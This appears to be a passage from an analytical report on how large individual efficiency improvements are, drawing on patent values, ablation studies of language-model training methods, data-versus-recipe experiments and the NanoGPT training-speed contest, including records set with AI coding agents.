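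The same problem arises if values are lognormal. When independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so someone who knew the variance for market size could subtract it to find the variance for the surplus per dollar. Harvard's royalties have a σ of about 2.28. If market size has a σ of 2.0, the surplus per dollar has a σ of 1.1. Raising the σ for market size by 10 percent, to 2.2, cuts the σ for the surplus per dollar almost in half, to 0.6.

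The σ left after the subtraction measures how much log gains vary in proportion to one another, not their absolute spread, because the surplus per dollar from a small improvement roughly equals its log gain. At σ = 0.6, an improvement one standard deviation above the median would have 1.8 times the median log gain. If the median gain were 1.05, that improvement's gain would be 1.09.

It would be better to find the spending that each invention affected, divide its value by that spending, and convert each ratio separately. For a constant elasticity other than 1, the conversion is

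g = [1 + (ε − 1)V/S]^(1/(ε − 1)).

This also works if large markets attract larger or smaller improvements, whereas the subtraction and the tail formula both assume that S and g are unrelated. But V has to be the total benefit, and a royalty or sale price is usually only part of it.

### Gains to a component and gains to the whole

Many inventions improve only one part of a larger process. If a component accounts for a fraction f of the total cost and an invention makes it k times as efficient, the remaining cost is 1 − f + f/k of the original. The gain to the whole is therefore

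g = 1/(1 − f + f/k).

However large k becomes, g can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs, found a faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that runs on the training chips. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23 percent faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. The log gain was 0.21 for the kernel and 0.01 for training as a whole, about a twentieth as much.

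A 23 percent increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by 19 percent. If this produced the whole 1 percent saving, the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time. Making it infinitely fast would have given a g of about 1.06.

Larger components leave more room for improvement. *ScaleFold* (2024) describes a faster way to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Attention, the part of the network that relates positions in the input, took 34 percent of the time in each training step. Layer normalisation, which rescales numbers inside the network, took 14 percent. The optimiser and two related procedures together took 15 percent. Eliminating the time spent on just one of these would give a g of at most 1.52, 1.16 or 1.18, respectively.

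If the percentages refer to the same total, eliminating the time spent on all three components would leave 37 percent of the training time, a 2.70-fold gain. Multiplying the three limits gives only 2.07. The log gains don't add because each component's share of the remaining time grows as the others shrink. A forecaster who adds the logarithms of gains from separate component tests can therefore get the wrong total even when every test is accurate.

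Making a component k times as efficient saves S × f × (1 − 1/k) dollars at fixed output, where S × f is the amount spent on that component. Differences in f therefore affect savings in the same way as differences in market size. If every invention doubled the efficiency of its component, but some components accounted for half of the cost and others for a thousandth, the savings would differ by a factor of 500.

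The largest gains may also occur where little money is at stake. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to speed up training and running models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. These improvements have a much larger g than the Gemini one. But Klarna saved half of its training cost and Google saved 1 percent, so Google saved more money if it spent over 50 times as much on training Gemini as Klarna spent on its model. Google DeepMind doesn't give the budgets, but that ratio is plausible.

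### Who receives the value

The surplus formula measures the benefit to everyone, while patent surveys and royalties measure only the owner's share. If the owner of a new method keeps charging the old price and output stays the same, the owner earns the whole saving. If competitors copy the method and prices fall, most of the benefit goes to customers.

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 show how hard it is to separate these shares. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that improved kernels helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, a 1.25-fold gain in serving efficiency. OpenAI said it was passing its efficiency gains on to customers. It cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent, but did not change the price of Sol, the most powerful version.

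Inferring the efficiency gains from these prices would give 5, 1.25 and 1. Some of the differences may come from different improvements to each model, but the company's profit margins may also have changed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese models had put OpenAI under pressure to justify its higher costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) dates a market-wide switch from technology-driven to competition-driven price falls to May 2024. A fall in price is therefore a poor measure of a technical gain, even when the seller attributes it to efficiency.

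An invention's private value is its total benefit times the fraction c that its owner keeps. Multiplying by c lowers the values, but because c lies between 0 and 1, Breiman's lemma implies that it doesn't change the tail index of a power law if c varies independently of the total benefit. The index can change if c depends on the size of the benefit.

For a published training method, c is close to zero, and the relevant S is the spending of every developer who can use the method. General-purpose methods published in the same year could therefore affect roughly the same total spending, and differences in their value would come mainly from g and from how widely they work. Patents on unrelated products don't share a market in this way, which is a strong reason not to apply the tail of patent values to training methods.

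Market size again affects dollar values when we compare methods from different years. If training spending triples every year, a method that saves 5 percent of it today saves more than the whole field spent on training three years ago.

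## Sizes of the improvements behind language-model training

Training experiments can measure g directly, without dollar values. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on well-known changes made to language models between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes gave small improvements and one gave an enormous improvement, but the estimate of its size depends on an extrapolation.

### Reverting one change at a time

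An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by commercial standards. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

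| Older choice | Newer choice | g |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

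Position encodings mark the order of the words, and activation functions are the non-linear steps inside each layer. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate a gain of about 2.

If the separate gains multiplied, including the one from replacing the LSTM, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9 times, about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale. Reverting one component breaks its fit with the others, so the test exaggerates that component's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original Model T.

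Four changes made since the original transformer fell further short, giving a combined gain of 1.33 times instead of the predicted 3.55. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs and is 23 percent of the predicted gain on a log scale. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7, or 78 percent. The gains clearly overlap, but how much is uncertain.

The measured size also depends on how well researchers tune the older method. SGD performed very poorly when each training step used more than 128 examples. With 64 examples per step and other recommended settings, its disadvantage shrank to the 1.67 in the table. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons, so sizes taken from the original papers would be too high.

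*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a second set of tests, using a larger model (a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters). Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, together gave a gain of about 3.5. This isn't directly comparable with the table, because FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. Josephson's team also picked methods that had appeared in several families of models, so their sample leaves out most failures.

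### From small models to 2023 budgets

To see how gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer resembling the original one. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The gain, which is the ratio of the two, grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

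The other scale-dependent improvement was a new rule for splitting compute between model size and data. Researchers had followed a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues until the Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that it made large models too big for the amount of data they were trained on. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the new rule using published formulas instead of training new models.

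They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The move from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The transformer contributes 72 percent of the log gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together contribute 88 percent. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

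### Why the ranking changes

The formula for the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and 7.3 at 10^23. If the gains in the table stay constant as compute grows, the Chinchilla rule gives a smaller gain than rotary encoding at 10^20 operations and a much larger one at the other two budgets.

Mixture-of-experts models might also move up the ranking. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that found the advantage of these models growing with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. Either estimate would make mixture-of-experts a larger improvement than the Chinchilla rule at 2023 budgets. However, the two estimates are far apart, and neither agrees with the constant gain of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

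The choice of baseline matters as much as the budget. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method, measured efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The size of a single step also depends on the baseline. The transformer's gain is 352-fold if developers follow the Kaplan rule and about 1,300-fold if they follow the Chinchilla rule, because the second figure includes the benefit of better allocation.

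A forecaster therefore has to choose the compute budget at which to measure an improvement. According to Forethought, an earlier version of the paper put the transformer's gain at about 91 at the compute budgets of 2017, when it was introduced. That figure is better than 352 for forecasting a new method's immediate effect, because 352 includes six years of budget growth.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

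The fitted exponents have error bars of 0.001 or less, but these reflect only the scatter of the points around each curve. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other two factors stay at 3.7 and 2.6, the transformer's own gain is between about 50 and 3,700.

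When they changed the exponent and kept the coefficient A fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the exponent this way also changes the losses at scales where they had measurements. A total of 17 would leave a gain of only 1.8 for the transformer, well below what they found in small models.

A more serious concern is that the LSTM may not have had a fair test. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings at every size might narrow the gap with transformers or change its slope. They did find that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than the one-layer version they used. Their training sequences were also only 128 tokens long, which may understate the benefit of rotary encoding, which was designed partly for longer texts.

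Anson Ho points out in an Epoch AI newsletter that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. He still finds the idea of scale dependence persuasive, but he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

An earlier study led by Ho used published results for hundreds of language models to estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain that rise but could account for only a 3,360-fold gain, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Ten overlooked improvements with a gain of 1.2 each would close the gap, and so would a single one with a gain of 6.5. The gap may also not be real. Parker Whitfill argued that models with more compute also tended to use better methods, which could have inflated Ho's estimate. Ho calls this a potentially devastating objection.

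### A tail index that depends on one case

Gundlach and colleagues give sizes for eight separate changes. The three largest are 352, 3.7 and 2, and the other five are those above 1.05 in the table. If we treat these as draws from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the Hill estimate of α is 8/9.61, or 0.83, so the distribution's mean is infinite.

Leaving out the transformer raises α to 1.87. With the transformer included, α ranges from 1.04 if its gain was 50 to 0.67 if its gain was 3,700, the two ends of the range from the sensitivity test. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, so whether it is finite here depends on the slope of a line fitted to small LSTMs.

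The estimate is just as sensitive to the smallest gains. Adding ten improvements with a gain of 1.05 would raise α from 0.83 to about 1.8, even with the largest gains unchanged. Developers make many small changes that never get published, so the true number of such improvements is unknown. The eight gains also come from different scales and overlap. They show what sizes are possible, but they aren't enough to determine the shape of the distribution.

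Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to improvements that need large amounts of compute, but he says nearly all the ones his team found were the transformer and its derivatives. His review therefore has the same difficulty, and most of the evidence for a heavy tail in this field is about one architecture.

### Small, medium and very large gains

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every leading AI company regularly discovers improvements, "frequently small ones (~1.2x)", sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. The improvements include changes to the architecture and better ways to run a model on existing hardware.

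A tenfold efficiency gain equals about 3.3 twofold gains or 13 gains of 1.2 times, compounded. Small improvements of 1.2 times therefore contribute more in total than tenfold ones only if they are more than about 13 times as common, and Amodei doesn't give frequencies. His description fits a wide range of tails. Under a Pareto distribution, one in five of the improvements that at least double efficiency would raise it at least tenfold if α were 1, but only one in 125 would if α were 3.

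Amodei guesses that the combined gains had reached about fourfold a year. His account is valuable because he can see results that companies keep secret. But he offers no data, and his essay argues that a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was unremarkable because progress is normally fast.

Steven Byrnes doubts that improvements to the learning method have been nearly this large. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, their combined gain since 2018 is less than a factor of 10. His estimate includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2 for methods they left out. If he is right, none of these changes alone gave a tenfold gain, and the largest gain probably came from mixture-of-experts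 models.

Byrnes puts several kinds of progress in separate categories, including better training data, hardware-specific optimisations, and methods for handling long texts. He can't quantify the effect of the long-text methods. He thinks the hardware optimisations have a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its capacity.

He suspects that Amodei counts some of the optimisations twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the connections between them reduce this to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. The company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, although the only lasting change is that it has more chips, which it already counts as growth in compute.

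Byrnes's case against Amodei depends partly on reading him as claiming a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which seems too strong a reading. Amodei gives 1.68-fold a year as his team's 2020 estimate and says that progress has probably sped up since. If the rate was 1.68 before 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the seven-year total would be about 330-fold. That is still much more than 37-fold, the product of Byrnes's factor of 10 and a Chinchilla gain of 3.7, so the two accounts conflict unless Amodei's figure includes progress that Byrnes counts elsewhere.

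Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected to his first version. One reader listed over a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the reader said gave about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that these methods fall outside the period the paper covers. The same reader said Byrnes's estimate of up to 20-fold for the effect of optimisations was far too high. By the reader's figures, training runs since 2019 had used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' capacity, a difference of less than a factor of 2.

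### Is most of the progress in the data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data could explain large gains in efficiency without any large change to the learning method. He says that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes this to data that companies have chosen or created for the tasks they care about. Millidge draws on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new methods on old and new data to see which matters more.

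Patel and Han ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them using up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different data sets aren't comparable, so they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7.

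Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the separate compute savings multiply to 44-fold, whereas the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. On a log scale, the joint gain is about 71 percent of the sum of the separate gains, close to the two-thirds that Gundlach and colleagues found for architectures.

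The factor of 12 accumulated over six years, at an average factor of about 1.5 a year, and each year's data set combines many decisions about collecting and filtering text. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources, performed much worse than the simpler data set before it, perhaps because its patents and legal opinions are of little use on general multiple-choice questions. The results are compatible with many small gains and some failures, but they can't show how large the effect of each decision was.

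The benefit of careful filtering may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can learn from a much bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites a study that found it is best not to filter when there is enough compute. If that is right, filtering would have a large g in small experiments and a small one in the largest models, whereas the transformer's g grows with scale.

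Patel and Han also warn against reading their result as proof that work on model design mattered little. Much of that work prevented large training runs from failing, and g can't capture this well. If an older method can't reach some level of performance with any amount of compute, its replacement has no finite gain at that level. A list of measured gains would omit such an improvement, even though it might matter more than anything on the list.

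Some data methods produce a large gain in one step, depending on what counts as training compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities while using 3 percent of its training compute. By his comparison, that is a more than 30-fold gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Leaving that out is reasonable only for a company that already has the larger model.

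Ho thinks both better data and scale-dependent methods played important roles, though he isn't convinced that either fully explains the measured progress. He notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which fits better with improvements in data. If progress comes mainly from data, the many modest gains of recent years are a reasonable guide to the likely size of the next improvement. They are a weaker guide if it comes mainly from scale-dependent methods, because larger budgets may then, Forethought argues, make worthwhile a set of ideas that had no advantage before.

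## Sizes of the steps in the NanoGPT training-speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by Keller Jordan, has produced dozens of measured gains on a single task. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The first entry, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others, took 45 minutes.

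METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, including Karpathy's starting point. The last record took 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the starting point.

A record measures time and g measures compute, but time and compute fell together in the first eight months. According to Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion, so a 15-fold speedup came with a 13.7-fold cut in tokens. If each token took about the same compute, nearly all of the speedup came from using less compute.

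### Old ideas and new ones

With help from the AI coding tool Claude Code, METR graded each record by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a software library or adapting a known method, account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. If the factors multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining 1.5-fold, or 11 percent of the total speedup on a log scale.

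Ideas that entrants imported directly from papers or libraries gave a combined 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest gave 1.6-fold. Imported ideas therefore supplied more than half of the total speedup on a log scale. Karpathy's program lacked many techniques that researchers already knew, so the early records mostly reflect how far behind it was and are a poor sample of the sizes of new inventions.

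Records set with newly invented ideas are more useful for forecasting. METR found only one among the first 20 records, the Muon optimiser, which cut training time by a factor of 1.26. About 19 of the later records, or a third, were inventions. Muon supplied roughly half of the combined log gain from inventions, so the others gave an average speedup of only about 1.3 percent each.

### Fitting the first 21 records

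In Kortum's model, the log gains of successive records follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. Fitting the model to the first 21 records takes four steps.

1. Divide each record time by the next one and take the natural logarithm. The second record cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, so g is 1.43 and the log gain is 0.360.
2. Average the 20 log gains. They add up to ln(45/2.933), or 2.73, so the mean is 0.137.
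3. Take the reciprocal, which gives a θ of 7.3. The standard error is 7.3/√20, or 1.6.
4. Compare the spread with that of an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Here the standard deviation is 0.117, slightly less than the mean.

| Record | Main changes | Minutes | g | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Padded embeddings, new activation function, two other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 | 14% |
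| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 | 13% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | 13% |
| 9 | New skip connections, two other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 | 10% |
| 3 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | 8% |
| Other 15 | | | 1.02–1.16 | 41% |

The two largest steps, which are the top tenth, make up 27 percent of the total log gain. In samples of 20 from an exponential distribution, the largest step makes up 18 percent on average and the largest two make up 31 percent, so the contest's steps are slightly more even than that distribution predicts. The top tenth's share is also far below the 48 to 93 percent found for returns on inventions, although those are shares of money rather than of log gains.

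With θ at 7.3, half of all records would be at least 10 percent faster than the previous record, one in ten would be at least 37 percent faster, and one in 160 would be at least twice as fast. These proportions fit the first eight months quite well.

### Smaller steps after three minutes

Because log gains add, we can extend the fit to all 77 records using only the first and last times and the number of steps. However, the timing rules changed after record 21. The organisers began timing ten initial training steps, which added 0.85 seconds. They also banned a compiler setting that had saved about 3 seconds of timed training but required about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Under the new rules and with newer software, record 21 took 3.014 minutes instead of 2.933. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, was therefore a gain of 0.8 percent, even though it is slower than record 21's original time.

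The following table uses 3.014 minutes as the starting point for the later records.

| Records | Steps | Speedup | Mean log gain | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.183 | 5.5 |
| 12–21 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.090 | 11 |
| 22–77 | 56 | 2.1 | 0.013 | 75 |
| All | 76 | 32 | 0.046 | 22 |

The average log gain per step was ten times larger in the first 20 steps than in the next 56. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference. Under the Pareto model the average should have stayed the same, so no single θ fits the whole contest.

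The combined value of 22 is especially misleading. It implies that only about one step in 1,600 should be 1.4-fold or larger, yet three of the 76 were. The eight largest steps account for at least 57 percent of the total log gain, compared with about a third under an exponential distribution. Much of this concentration comes from mixing large early steps with small late ones, so the pooled list alone could lead a reader to conclude mistakenly that log gains are heavy-tailed.

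Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that improvements in video-game speedrunning records follow a power-law pattern. In one simple version, the record time falls as n^(−b), where n is the number of records so far. The log gain from the nth record is then about b/n, so the steps shrink as records accumulate. In the NanoGPT contest, b is 0.57 between records 21 and 77, which predicts a gain of about 0.7 percent at record 82. A submission from May 2026, when the contest had 81 records, lowered the time from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, or 0.7 percent. One match doesn't prove the rule, but the rule looks much better than a constant θ for predicting the next step in this contest.

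A search with exponentially distributed ideas would also produce shrinking steps, because each record would add the same amount of training speed on average. The first 20 steps added an average of 0.72 times the speed of Karpathy's program, and the next 56 added an average of 0.30 times, so the steps shrank faster than an exponential distribution implies. Part of the decline could be because entrants moved from importing known techniques to inventing new ones. They may also have started submitting smaller changes as large ones became scarce.

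### One record can contain several changes

The contest's page describes the changes in each record, and by a rough count the 20 records after the first contain 38 changes. Record 5, the largest step, combined four changes, and record 20 combined at least five for a gain of only 5 percent. Dividing the total log gain by 38 instead of 20 gives a mean of 0.072 per change and a θ of 14, about twice the original estimate.

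A single invention can also be spread over several records. Muon produced a 1.26-fold gain in record 3, "Muon improvements" added a 1.12-fold gain in record 4, and spreading Muon's overhead across the chips added a 1.16-fold gain in record 6. Counted as one invention, the three give a 1.63-fold gain. The size of the contest's largest invention therefore depends on whether later refinements count as part of it.

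*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 separate changes from mid-2025, when the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The estimates range from 0.5 to 4 seconds, with a median of 1.5 and a mean of 1.75. The two largest make up 29 percent of the 28-second total. The mean saving was about 1.1 percent of the run time in that period, close to the average for all records after the 21st.

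These estimates vary less than an exponential distribution would, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. But the author rounded them to half-seconds and listed nothing smaller than 0.5. Adding dozens of changes worth a tenth of a second each would make the distribution much more skewed without increasing the total time saved by much.

Random variation makes such small changes hard to detect. A new record usually needs enough repeated runs to show, at p < 0.01, that its average loss is no higher than 3.28, though the organisers waive this test for changes that affect only the speed of the software. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tested the change behind the 81.2-second submission. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 training steps alone saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss by 0.00375, which was too much. The loss varied by about 0.0014 between identical runs,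 equivalent to about 0.6 seconds of training, which was as large as the entire gain they submitted.

Their successful change adjusts the output of the attention layers to remove information the model already has. It lowered the loss enough to allow 30 fewer steps, but the extra calculation made each step slower. The number of steps fell by 2.1 percent and the time by only 0.7 percent, so the gain is three times as large when measured in steps.

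Leaving out the smallest gains makes the fitted θ too low. For an exponential distribution the correction is easy, because the average excess over any cutoff is still 1/θ. The smallest log gain in the first 21 records is 0.02. If entrants submitted only gains of at least that size, the mean excess is 0.117 and θ rises from 7.3 to 8.6. The correction matters more for later records, where a cutoff of 0.005 and a mean of 0.013 would make θ about 120 instead of 75.

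### Counting the failures

The list of records contains only successes. In Kortum's model, leaving out the failures doesn't bias the estimate of θ, but it means the list can't be used to estimate the chance that an untried idea will beat the record.

We also can't infer the number of failures from the number of records. If entrants drew ideas independently from one fixed distribution, they would need about 10^33 draws to produce 77 records on average. The contest has produced far more records than independent draws would, because entrants build on the current best program, as incremental attempts do in Yin and Wang's model.

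A few entrants have described their failures. The Yale team tried a couple of dozen branches (separate versions of the program) to get one record. About a third failed in the first run, and most of the rest didn't help either. Several new optimisers needed more than the contest's roughly 1,500 steps to become useful. One idea made the program 15 percent faster but raised the loss by 0.04, more than ten times the increase from cutting 30 steps. The contributor behind most of the mid-2025 improvements recommends having 20 bad ideas first and learning from them.

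If one idea in 24 succeeds and gives a gain of 0.7 percent, the average log gain per idea is 0.0003. This is probably too high for a typical entrant, since teams that never set a record have less reason to publish their attempts.

### What AI agents have contributed

By April 2026, four records listed an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR classifies all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. It doesn't take this as evidence that agents have worse ideas than people, because four recent human records chosen at random would look similar. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human entrants had missed.

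The 2025 list includes three changes by "the Hive AI", apparently the system from the company Hiverge behind the first of these records. Together, the three changes saved an estimated 2 seconds, or a little over 1 percent. In June 2026, an AI-driven project by Recursive made a larger improvement, cutting the record by 3 percent, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang 2026). That is more than four times the gain the b/n rule would predict at that stage, though it may combine several changes.

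METR (2026) warns that reports about AI contributions to such contests over-represent successes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is unusually useful because it also counts the attempts. For about two weeks, the company let two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on a separate track of the contest. Entrants on this track can change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

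The agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and lowered the record from the human best of 2,990 steps to 2,930. This is a log gain of 0.020, or 2 percent fewer steps. The average log gain per run was about two millionths.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the Yale team's 0.0003 per idea. Many of the 10,000 runs tested different settings for the same method or repeated a run to check for luck, so the number of distinct ideas was far smaller. The agents also made more progress than the final 2 percent. They first aimed to beat 3,500 steps, and the human record improved while they worked. But much of their progress came from combining methods that people had published during the contest, so the agents don't deserve credit for the whole reduction from 3,500 to 2,930 steps.

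When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents did better at searching settings and combining existing methods, and they rarely tried removing anything. One thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest cut the best result by about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. People intervened about 100 times, sometimes just to check on the work. Prime Intellect calls the experiment a lower bound on what agents could do. The agents often abandoned promising methods before tuning them properly, so some of the failures may be weak evidence against the ideas.

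### Do the gains survive at larger sizes?

A second track of the contest uses a model with 350 million parameters and a lower target loss. The baseline took 5.8 hours to train, and the next record, set in January 2025, took 29.3 minutes, an 11.9-fold speedup. Jordan had scaled up the methods from the smaller track, where entrants had by then achieved a 15-fold speedup over 19 records. On a log scale, about 91 percent of that gain carried over to a model nearly three times as large. Counting each record on the larger track as a single idea would therefore make this collection of methods look like one very large improvement.

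An earlier test used a larger model. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an older copy of the contest's page, reports that the October 2024 program, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, for $233 instead of $576. The gain was 2.5-fold, compared with about 3.4 to 3.8-fold on the small model at that date, or roughly 70 percent as large on a log scale. The two comparisons use different programs and targets, so they don't establish how quickly the gains shrink as models grow.

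Jordan expects some of the methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Muon has scaled well enough for the developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, to adopt it. Karpathy reported that nanochat, his program for training small chatbots, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests for about $73, partly because of improvements from the speedrun (quoted in Willison 2026). GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Part of the 600-fold reduction comes from cheaper hardware, so it isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

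METR also cites separate analyses by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill of progress since GPT-2. The two analyses agree closely on the annual reduction in training operations, but Gundlach estimates a 75-fold total reduction in cost and Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on the same hardware. Whitfill's figure includes faster arithmetic and better use of the chips, which a forecaster would have to separate from savings in compute to measure an algorithmic gain.

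The contest can't measure gains that appear only in larger training runs, as most of the transformer's gains did. It also excludes better training data. In January 2025 an entrant finished in 2.77 minutes, against an official record of 2.992, by using a different tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The new tokeniser's vocabulary was almost half the size, which reduced computation. The 8 percent gain was larger than either of the next two official steps on record at the time, but it isn't among the 77 records because the rules require the original tokens.

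## Whether the most valuable inventions and papers can be picked out in advance

Entrants in the NanoGPT contest found out which ideas worked by running them. If someone could tell beforehand which ideas would work, a forecaster shouldn't give every new idea the same prior. A promising idea would get a prior with a higher centre and less spread, and a laboratory that ran only promising ideas would find larger improvements than one that chose at random.

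How far the prior should move depends on the correlation, ρ, between the prediction and the logarithm of value. Suppose both follow bell curves. If an idea scores z standard deviations above average, the mean of its log value rises by ρσz, and the standard deviation shrinks from σ to

σ√(1 − ρ²).

If σ is 2 and ρ is 0.9, an idea that scores two standard deviations above average has a median value 37 times the median for all ideas, and the remaining σ is 0.87. If ρ is 0.1, the idea's median value is only 1.5 times the overall median, and the remaining σ is 1.99, so the forecaster knows almost as little as before. Many studies report ρ², the share of the variance that the prediction explains.

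### Traits of patents

Gambardella and colleagues compared the values inventors gave their patents in the PatVal survey with four traits of each patent: the citations it received, the references it made, its number of claims (the separate points it protects) and the number of countries in which the owner applied. All four rise with value, but together they explain only 2.7 percent of its variance. Citations explain as much as the other three combined, but they mostly arrive too late to help forecast a patent's value at the time of filing.

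Adding the country, technology and patent class raises the explained share to 11.3 percent. Some of this increase may only reflect differences in market size between industries.

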